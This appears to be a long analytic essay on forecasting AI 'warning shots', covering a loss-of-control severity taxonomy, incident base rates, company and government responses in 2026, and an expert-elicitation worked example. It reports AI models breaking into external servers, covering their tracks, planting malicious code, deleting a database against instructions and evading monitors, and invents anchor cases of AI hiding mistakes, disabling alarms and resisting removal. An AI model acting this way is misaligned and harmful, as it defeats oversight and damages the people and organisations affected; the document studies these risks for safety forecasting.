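The harm an incident has done so far can be a poor guide to how dangerous it was, because some harmful processes are harder to stop than others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore use two axes in their taxonomy of loss of control. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt, including stopping the AI from doing more harm and stopping whatever it has already set in motion.

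They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the top of the range being human extinction. To put these on one graph, they converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀($550 trillion).

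Each tenfold rise in damage adds 6.8 points to an incident's severity score. An incident that costs $1 million scores 41, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios scores 71.

The taxonomy has three categories. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and do less than $1.4 billion (62 points) in damage. Stix and colleagues based this threshold on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. "Bounded loss of control" covers events that do great damage but that people can eventually contain, and "strict loss of control" covers permanent catastrophes such as extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

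None of the 12 is a deviation, so Stix and colleagues argue that deviations shouldn't count as loss of control, though some may be early signs of it. Their examples of deviations from 2025 are a coding AI that wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The 2026 break-ins are also deviations on any plausible estimate of the damage. The taxonomy can distinguish an embezzling AI from a world war, but it puts nearly every incident that has actually happened in the same category.

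The second axis, persistence, currently adds no information. The scenarios contained so little detail about it that the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the scenarios rank in the same order on persistence as on severity.

Judging persistence separately, using the researchers' own definition, changes the order. Below is one possible ranking of four of the incidents, based on rough judgments.

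| Incident | Rank by harm | Rank by persistence | Reason for the persistence rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's break-in | 1 | 3 | The model carried on after recognizing a real company, but only until each run ended |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | 2 | 2 | The package ran on machines the model had never targeted, and the model was preparing another when its time ran out |
| The research model's break-in | 3 | 4 | The model stopped by itself |
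| Attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's test | 4 | 1 | The model covered its tracks and considered a new identity, and other agents reused accounts left online |

Ranking the incidents by persistence instead of harm moves the attempt during AISI's test from last to first. Switching off one agent wouldn't necessarily have ended the activity, because other agents could have picked up the accounts and instructions left online. The activity was still easy to stop, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour of discovering it. A more capable model that behaved the same way might be harder to stop, which is a reason to record persistence even when the harm is zero.

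How hard an incident is to notice and how hard it is to stop would be better as separate entries, because both affect how long it lasts. Stix and colleagues partly justify their use of economic damage by arguing that persistent events take longer to interrupt. But Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on September 28, 72 days after the model had sent it, and only then halted the automated test. Measured by time, the incident was far more persistent than the attempt AISI caught, even though the test was very easy to stop once someone had noticed the problem.

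The taxonomy also has no clear place for an event that does little damage but is very persistent. Suppose an AI copied itself onto thousands of computers, did $1 million of damage, and nobody could remove it. The dollar threshold would make this a deviation, but deviations are by definition easy to contain. Most people who worry about AI takeover would find this more alarming than a $2 billion accident that ended in an afternoon.

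### How official categories sort the same events

Governments and international bodies have their own categories, but these mostly define what counts as an incident, not how severe it is. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, for example, labels events as incidents or hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm), so a stolen database and a million deaths would both be incidents. MIT's tracker is more useful for this purpose because it rates the severity of individual incidents.

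Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend entirely on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers every break-in in the table that wasn't a case of misuse, and even the Philadelphia tip. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes all of them. Stix and colleagues think the European wording should be read more narrowly, because the code concerns risks that significantly affect the EU's market. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI must report, so the choice of definition could determine what the public hears about.

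Even with a fixed definition, two careful readers might code an incident differently. Anthropic, for example, examined the same three incidents twice in six weeks and changed its diagnosis from mostly operational failure to misalignment. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry dated September 1, still gives the earlier diagnosis. Its AI-generated summary attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments and dates them from April to July. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed its new diagnosis and a fourth case, from January. Anyone who had counted misalignment incidents from the database on September 1 could have missed all four.

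### Why incident counts make poor base rates

In a forecast for 2027 based on the number of AI incidents in 2026, even the choice of what to divide by makes an enormous difference. Dividing by the length of the period would be convenient, but that kind of base rate works better for hurricanes than for AI incidents.

| Search | Runs with unauthorized actions | Records examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
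| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

These rates are all correct, but they describe different situations. Most of the 481 million records came from situations in which the model had no internet access and couldn't have broken into anything. AISI's exercise had open internet access, safety filters switched off, and a task that was sometimes impossible by permitted means. A forecaster needs to know how often models will be in situations like AISI's next year, and can't get that from the incident count.

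The rates also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is encouraging, but those two models took the action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

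The incidents are also not independent. Anthropic's four break-ins, Meta's, and one of OpenAI's all involved test environments from Irregular, and at least five of the six came from the same fault. If we count them as six independent events and assume that nothing changes, the chance of at least one more in an equally long period is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.8%. If we count them as one event that showed up in six places, the chance is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Neither estimate is of much use if Irregular has permanently fixed the fault.

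Reporting bias is a further problem. The disclosures bunched together in July and August because OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to look, but the break-ins go back at least to January. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. An expert quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed. Misuse is probably even harder to count. Anthropic could expose the 2025 spying operation because the hackers used its service, but hackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with its developer.

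Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how much a company can miss in its own files. The first found three of the four known incidents. The second, much wider search found all four and no others of similar severity, which is some evidence that the list is complete. But both relied on AI to read the records, so they may have missed the same incidents. A newer monitoring system that Anthropic tested on the old incidents would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the case as having no real stakes.

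Bias of this kind can distort the shape of the severity curve as well as its height. Suppose 100 incidents cost at least $1 million each, and ten of those cost at least $10 million. If every tenfold rise in damage makes incidents ten times rarer, we should expect 0.1 incidents of at least $1 billion. But if all ten of the larger incidents become public and only ten of the 90 smaller ones do, the public record shows 20 incidents of at least $1 million and ten of at least $10 million. A tenfold rise in damage then seems to make incidents only twice as rare, and extending that pattern gives 2.5 incidents of at least $1 billion, 25 times the correct figure. If companies instead hide their worst failures and publish their mild ones, the estimate will be too low.

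A count of harmful incidents leaves out near misses. The number of successful attacks depends on how many attempts AI systems make and how often people or safeguards fail to stop them. Suppose AI agents make ten serious attempts a year to plant malicious code, and 5% get through. That is an average of 0.5 successes a year, with a 61% chance of none in a given year. If the agents become more persuasive and 30% get through, the average rises to three, and the chance of at least one success in a year is 95%. By counting attempts, people could have seen this risk even in a year with no successes.

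AISI's report supports taking near misses seriously. Several of the attempts it describes came close to succeeding, and were stopped more by an alert person than by any technical barrier. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to overlook. The maintainer who turned down Mythos 5's code could have mistaken the episode for an ordinary attempt by human hackers. AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines.

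## Forecasting the response as well as the harm

A near miss can't warn people who never hear about it, and those who do hear may disagree about whether it was alarming. The response can be large when the harm is small, or the reverse, so a government that plans to act after a warning shot needs to forecast both the harm and what people will do about it.

### Why a failure may not warn anyone

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot (otherwise people would call it a disaster), so anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a bug. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to anything, because they will call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them.

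Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that appeared in early 2023. It threatened to kill users or report them to the police, which people found hilarious because it could do neither. They set it to music and shared memes about it, Microsoft kept patching it, and the novelty wore off. Gwern expects weak AI systems' attempts at deception to seem similarly amateurish and perhaps even adorable. A small child who coldly threatens to kill you is also funny, but only because nearly all children grow up to be moral adults, an assurance nobody has about AI.

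People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Some see the close calls of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war almost happened, and others as evidence that it was never going to happen. Gwern connects this with the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents. After a steel plant blows up, investigators usually find a series of earlier faults that people ignored because nothing bad had followed and they had reasons to keep working.

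The accident reports are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because investigators write them about plants that blew up. A plant where people took the first fault seriously may never have an accident to investigate, so the reports can't show how often people ignore warnings.

Gwern's objection mainly concerns failures that do little harm, but severe harm doesn't guarantee a useful response either. Societies fought COVID-19 with lockdowns and vaccines, but have done little of the obvious preparation for another pandemic, such as monitoring wastewater or stockpiling protective equipment. A forecast about AI has to distinguish these two kinds of response, because a government could repair all the damage from an AI disaster and do nothing to prevent the next one.

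### Two forecasts that include the response

The forecaster Eli Lifland once quickly estimated the chance that warning shots would lead to a flourishing future, assuming that doom would follow without them. He multiplied four probabilities, two of which concern the people working on AI alignment and their allies in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

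| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| These communities have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between doom and flourishing | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

Lifland called the numbers very rough. He also thought 0.66% was pretty high for something that might make a difference to AI risk.

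Raising the probability of a warning shot would change Lifland's answer the least. If one were certain to happen, the product would rise only from 0.66% to 0.88%. If the plan had a 10% chance of success instead of 5%, the product would double.

His calculation covers only one route, in which the alignment and effective altruism communities have a plan and persuade others to adopt it. A government might act effectively without consulting either. Because he assumed doom by default, the calculation also excludes the possibility that a warning shot makes things worse.

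Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more capable AI, thought a warning shot would more likely make things worse. He had in mind an event about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which would mean at least roughly 300 deaths. It would also have to be widely blamed on AI. He gave such an event a 12% chance of ever happening.

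He then supposed that, without any warning shots, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive in 2050, with a 1% chance of things going well. If a warning shot happened in 2023, he gave these probabilities for its effect:

| Effect of the warning shot | Bensinger's probability |
|---|---|
| No major effect | 85% |
| Makes the situation a lot worse | 12% |
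| Makes the situation a lot better | 3% |

So if it had a major effect, there was an 80% chance (12 out of 15) that the effect would be bad. He also assumed there would be 27 years to use the warning, far more than he really expected. The most helpful case he could imagine was an accident with a narrow AI system, decades before AGI, that made it respectable for serious technical people to discuss frightening outcomes and perhaps delayed AGI by five years. He was more excited by the idea of an excellent alignment podcast becoming popular with AI researchers.

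These odds don't quite settle whether a warning shot would be bad on average, because someone who starts with a 1% chance of success has little to lose. Suppose a bad reaction reduces that chance to zero and a good one raises it to *b*. The average chance after a warning shot is then

0.85 × 1% + 0.12 × 0% + 0.03 × *b*.

This equals the original 1% when *b* is 5%, so a warning shot would help on average if a good reaction made success more than five times as likely. Bensinger seems to have expected a smaller improvement. In a separate example, he guessed that ten more years before AGI would double the chance of success. Doubling 1% to 2% would make the average 0.91%, slightly worse than with no warning shot.

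Lifland's 75% and Bensinger's 12% are hard to compare as forecasts of how often AI will fail, because Lifland didn't define a warning shot and Bensinger set a high bar for one. They may have disagreed less about the number of accidents than about whether an event would be useful if it didn't resemble the dangers that alignment researchers fear most. Lifland thought it might be, while Bensinger worried that people would react by deciding that narrow AI had been the real risk all along.

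### Seven conditions for an effective warning

In 2026, opponents of building superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans, published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They grade each type of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on seven criteria. The table summarizes their reasoning about a cyberattack that uses AI to disrupt a service such as power, water or fuel.

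| Criterion | What it requires | An attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Hackers have already done this without AI, though defenders may get the best AI tools first |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to act | Plausible, since AI agents can already carry out much of an attack |
| Visceral | It makes an impression | A fairly easy pass, because people notice when a basic service stops |
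| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Doubtful if attacks become worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what observers thought plausible | Doubtful unless the damage, or the AI's contribution, is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was involved, whether or not it was | Fairly likely, because AI agents often leave traces |
| Provokes backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, because they may want more AI for defense |

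Two older attacks show that technical severity is a poor guide to the impression an event makes. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was sophisticated, but few people other than security specialists remember it outside Ukraine. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, affected only the company's billing systems. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and panicked drivers lined up to buy gas.

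Backlash seems to be the hardest criterion for an infrastructure attack to meet. After exposing the spying operation in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities that helped the hackers also made Claude crucial for defense. A government could easily accept that argument after a power cut and spend more on AI. If a hostile country carried out the attack during a wider crisis, people would probably blame that country and forget about the software.

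Attribution could also fail in a much deadlier event. A campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this minimizes costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. This event would rank far above the break-ins of 2026 on a severity scale, but it might lead to less change.

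A list of seven requirements can make success look less likely than it is, because the requirements aren't independent. If they were, an event with an 80% chance of meeting each one would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all (0.8⁷). But an attack that left a large city without water for a month would be more visceral and surprising than one that caused a brief outage, and more likely to turn people against AI. According to the framework, society might also wake up without a sudden event, though this would be much harder.

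They want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, which affects what they count as a successful response. If an attack led a government to secure every water plant in the country, they would consider the backlash misdirected, while someone mainly worried about cyberattacks would be delighted. They conclude that a warning shot may never lead to an appropriate response, so people should act now. That conclusion depends on which responses they consider appropriate, as well as on their forecast of how people behave.

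*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a further reason for pessimism. It argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that people could survive, so any survivable disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People can then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to quickly build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

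### Why a warning might help

Other people expect warning shots to help because governments are much better at reacting to failures than at preventing dangers they have never seen. After a visible failure, a politician can support a rule without defending a theory about future AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a similar position. He thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, but said it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and on knowing enough about the danger to write sensible rules.

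This argument is strongest when people have prepared. In Lifland's calculation, people could raise the 50% for having a plan and the 35% for having enough influence by drafting a law in advance or getting officials to agree beforehand on which events would justify a pause. The pessimists accept part of this. According to the 2026 framework, a warning shot may lead to new policy only if a well-developed proposal already has advocates in the right places, although the framework's grades don't account for this.

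An accident can also be useful without persuading any skeptics. People in aviation already want planes to be safe, but investigators still study crashes because each one contains details that nobody would have thought of in advance. AI developers can learn from accidents in the same way. The framework's backlash criterion does not count this benefit, since engineers can fix a fault without becoming hostile to AI. The benefit is smaller if the most dangerous systems fail in ways that weaker ones never do, as Soares and Kokotajlo both expect.

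The concerned experts in the 2023 study may have expected a response like this when they came to see escalating disasters as mildly good news. The events of 2026 are a more direct test of whether such a response occurs, at least after failures that did little damage.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would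 add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff were expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI took its August measures in response to both the break-in and a test result. It had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had no part in the break-in. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the break-in and the test result each contributed to the measures.

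The cause of the next pause is clearer. On September 2, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused training of its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found new flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1.

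OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That decision wasn't a direct response to an incident, but the Hugging Face break-in may have contributed indirectly by raising those standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stricter alignment requirements from the break-in.

Anthropic reacted differently to its own models' break-ins. In August, while OpenAI was describing its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In October, Anthropic found that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, including government ones, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports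 that the cutoff will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. The workarounds were milder than the break-ins but led to a broader restriction on evaluations.

The strongest government action came before any of this, and no incident caused it. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

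Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to a harmful result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and the government may have had concerns it didn't share, since its letter gave no details. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports of fears that a group linked to China might use the bypass to reach Mythos. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

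| Response | Main reason given | Traceable to an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Researchers found a way around safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, disclosed in August | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Partly |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A research model reached the internet | Yes |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't yet meet safety standards | Indirectly at most |
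| Anthropic's cutoff of live internet access, October | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Yes |

These explanations come mostly from the companies themselves, which may have had other reasons, such as reassuring customers or getting ahead of regulators. Still, they count against the strongest version of Gwern's argument. OpenAI could have called the September incident an easily fixed configuration error, but it stopped training its most capable models. But much of both companies' response was better containment, which Gwern might call another round of patches. OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they train models, though it is too early to know whether that addressed the cause.

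The size of a response doesn't show how good it is either. In October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the system's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

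After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for ways around AI safeguards. The draft scores each one on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Because the scale measures potential harm, it can be applied before anyone has misused the method. Anthropic also wants to tie its response to the score, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe cases. Agreeing on this in advance makes it harder to explain a failure away afterward.

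### Will governments wait for a disaster?

In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would cite safety as a reason to restrict an AI system's first release to the public. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

A forecast of a response needs a counting rule as precise as one for harm. The June order came two days after the survey closed, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that it didn't count because the models were already out. Anthropic had released them on June 9, three days before the order. A similar government order a week earlier might already have given the question a positive answer.

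The same experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance of a major AI harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2031. Even if every such event led to a restriction, that would explain at most 16 of the 50 percentage points. The other 34 must come from futures in which a government restricts a release without a disaster of that size. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but the gap is large. Experts apparently expect governments to act after a smaller event, or after a worrying test result, as the US did in June.

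Their written reasons fit this. Those who expected a restriction soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model from the public, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited the enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. They also thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. If it does, OpenAI's pauses could make a government restriction less likely, and a forecaster shouldn't treat company action as a step toward regulation.

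### A table of harm and response

Forecasters could record both quantities in one table, with a row for each level of harm and a column for each level of response. The table below uses the invented forecaster from the start, who gave a 40% chance that the worst AI event of the next five years would cause between $100 million and $10 billion in damage. The columns show the strongest response within a year of the event that a developer or government officially attributes to it. Only one row is complete, and its numbers are also invented.

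| Damage from the worst event | At most, fixes to the specific fault | A developer pauses training or withdraws a model | A government restricts one developer | A government restricts all frontier developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million, or no event | | | | | 10% |
| $1 million to $100 million | | | | | 40% |
| $100 million to $10 billion | 12% | 16% | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| $10 billion or more | | | | | 10% |

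To fill in the row, the forecaster first assumes that the worst event falls in this range and divides 100% among the four responses, here 30%, 40%, 25% and 5%. Multiplying each by 40%, the chance that the worst event falls in this range, gives the numbers in the table. The chance that the worst event is this large and that a government imposes a restriction because of it is 12% (10% + 2%). Given a worst event of this size, the chance of such a restriction is 30%.

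Once the other rows are complete, comparing them shows how much the forecaster thinks the response depends on the damage. If the chance of a government restriction is 30% after both a $10 million event and a $1 billion one, the forecaster doesn't expect the extra damage to make a restriction more likely. If it rises from 5% to 60%, the forecaster thinks a government waiting for a warning shot probably won't act after the smaller event but probably will after the larger one. Kokotajlo suspected that he and Shah disagreed mainly about how people would react to small failures. A table like this could have shown that disagreement in its top rows even if they agreed on every total.

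A response counts only if it is officially attributed to the incident. OpenAI's August pause would count, because the company named the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for it. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra probably wouldn't, because the stated reason was the model's failure to meet safety standards. The rule will miss some real effects, but without it forecasters could argue over what a company would have done without the incident.

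The table also leaves out responses to anything except the worst event. It would omit the June order, which followed a research finding that had harmed nobody. Forecasters who want the overall chance of government action should ask for it separately, as LEAP did. They should also ask whether the response would reduce the danger. If a government reacted to a cyberattack by restricting one foreign developer and doubling its own military AI budget, that response would be counted in the third column, and Bensinger would probably say it had made things a lot worse.

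## A worked comparison of two forecasters

Two forecasters can use a severity scale to find out what they disagree about, provided they settle the definitions before either gives a number. Forecasters A and B, their probabilities, and the cases they discuss are all invented for this example. The order of the steps comes mostly from expert elicitation, a field that studies how to turn people's judgment into probabilities without distorting it.

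One of the field's main protocols is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a SHELF workshop in which the experts agreed on exactly what they were estimating, reviewed the same file of evidence and wrote down their judgments privately. Only then did they reveal their answers and discuss them. Adapted to warning shots, the steps are:

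1. Write down the counting rule and the levels.
2. Classify the anchor cases separately, compare, and fix the rule wherever the answers differ.
3. Read the same evidence.
4. Give probabilities privately.
5. Check the arithmetic, look at what the numbers imply, and revise.
6. Reveal the numbers and find where they differ most.
7. Ask for new probabilities that assume a particular answer to a suspected crux.
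8. Agree on how to score the forecasts, and file them.

The shared evidence matters because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. If A has just read about AI models breaking into companies and B hasn't, their numbers may differ for that reason alone. O'Hagan thinks a group needs an experienced facilitator, though according to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should manage.

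### Agreeing on what counts

A and B adopt this rule:

| Part of the rule | What A and B agree on |
|---|---|
| Period | January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2031 |
| AI's causal role | An AI system does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, and the damage probably wouldn't have happened otherwise |
| Size | All damage from the same failure within 90 days counts as one event, and each death counts as $10 million |
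| Exclusions | Misuse, and any disaster from which humanity can't recover |
| Judge | A majority of a three-person panel that both forecasters trust |

They then define four levels of harm, with one anchor case for each.

| Level | Damage from one event | Anchor case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million or more | A coding agent ignores an instruction and deletes a retailer's order records, which cost $3 million to rebuild |
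| 2 | $100 million or more | An AI that orders drugs for a chain of hospitals hides its mistakes to protect its performance rating, and 15 patients die |
| 3 | $10 billion or more | An AI that helps run a power grid turns off alarms that keep interrupting it, and a week-long blackout costs $20 billion |
| 4 | $1 trillion or more | AI agents copy themselves across thousands of data centers, resist removal and freeze payments in dozens of countries for a month, at a cost of $2 trillion |

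All four anchors are near the bottom of their levels, because the mildest qualifying case shows how much harm a level requires. The scale covers only harm, so forecasters who also care about takeover attempts that do no damage need a separate question.

A and B now get the four cases with the levels removed and classify them separately. They agree on three. A puts the hospital case at level 2, but B says it doesn't count, because a pharmacist approved every order and so a person made the final decision. They add a sentence to the rule saying that a person's approval makes no difference if the AI misled that person. B then puts the case at level 2 too.

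Without this step, B's level 2 forecast would have left out every failure that a person had signed off on, possibly a large share of them. B's number would have been lower than A's, and they might have argued about how dangerous AI is when they only disagreed about whether to count failures that a pharmacist had signed off on.

### Asking about damage or asking about probability

There are two common ways to elicit a forecaster's curve. One is to name a level of damage and ask how likely an event is to reach it, which gives an exceedance probability. The other is to name a probability and ask for the corresponding level of damage, which gives a quantile. For example, the median is the amount of damage that the worst event of the period is equally likely to be above or below.

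Naming a level of damage can influence the probability a forecaster gives. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had said they were Muslim in the 2011 census, and how likely that more than 2 million had. The roughly 90 people who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions than the roughly 90 who got the 2 million question first. A forecaster who starts by thinking about a trillion-dollar disaster may likewise give higher probabilities for other levels of damage. Under SHELF, individuals therefore give quantiles, so that all the numbers come from the experts. SHELF allows fixed thresholds in the group discussion, by which time people have already mentioned plenty of figures.

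Experiments don't clearly favor either format. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found that fixed thresholds gave slightly more accurate answers, took less time and were more popular with participants. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people use both formats and found quantiles better for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. But quantiles confused people more, and some gave lower amounts for higher quantiles. The study's probability format had people divide 100% among five ranges, so the study didn't directly test exceedance probabilities.

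A and B should answer in the same format, because a difference in format alone could produce a large gap between their forecasts. When surveys ask AI researchers about future milestones, some versions give a year and ask for a probability, and others give a probability and ask for a year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that answers to the two versions differed on all of its prediction questions, though they ought to match. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for a probability.

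For warning shots, thresholds seem the better choice despite the risk of anchoring, because the most important events are so unlikely. SHELF relies on medians and quartiles, which give little information about an event with a 1% chance. Asking for more extreme quantiles doesn't help much. O'Hagan asked people how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating, but both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. To limit anchoring, A and B both answer from level 1 up, then repeat the exercise a week later from level 4 down and reconcile any differences.

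Exceedance questions also avoid people's tendency to split probability equally among categories, which may have affected the MIT panel's points. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, people gave an average of 7.7% to "less than 60". When he split that category in two, the two parts received a combined 10.4%.

But a yes-or-no question introduces its own bias toward 50%. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the original experiments on this effect with 603 people and found it in most of the scenarios, though it was weaker than before.

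This could make exceedance questions worse at the top of the scale. Suppose someone believes that a level-4 event has a 1% chance. Drifting a tenth of the way toward 50% would raise their answer to 5.9%, while drifting a tenth of the way toward 20%, an equal share for each of five outcomes, would raise it to only 2.9%. A and B can guard against this in step 5 by converting their answers into highest-level distributions and asking whether they believe those too. A forecaster who thinks level 4 is very unlikely might not notice anything odd about 5.9% alone, but could well object to it next to 7% for level 3.

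### Where A and B disagree

These are their final answers:

| | A: this level or above | B: this level or above | A: highest level reached | B: highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | (not applicable) | (not applicable) | 10% | 20% |
| Level 1 | 90% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Level 2 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 3 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Level 4 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

A simple measure of the distance between them is half the sum of the differences in their highest-level distributions:

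(10 + 10 + 0 + 11 + 9) / 2 = 20 points.

A would have to move 20 percentage points of probability to match B's distribution. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give on any yes-or-no question about how bad the worst event will be. They differ by this much on whether there will be an event at level 3 or above, to which A gives 30% and B gives 10%.

The distance doesn't show what causes the disagreement. The exceedance probabilities differ by 10, 20, 20 and 9 points from level 1 to level 4, which misleadingly suggests that A and B nearly agree about the worst disasters. Dividing each exceedance probability by the one for the level below shows why this is misleading, because it gives the chance that severity reaches a level, given that it has already reached the level below.

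| Question | A | B | A's answer divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any event reach level 1? | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| If so, does any reach level 2? | 67% | 50% | 1.3 |
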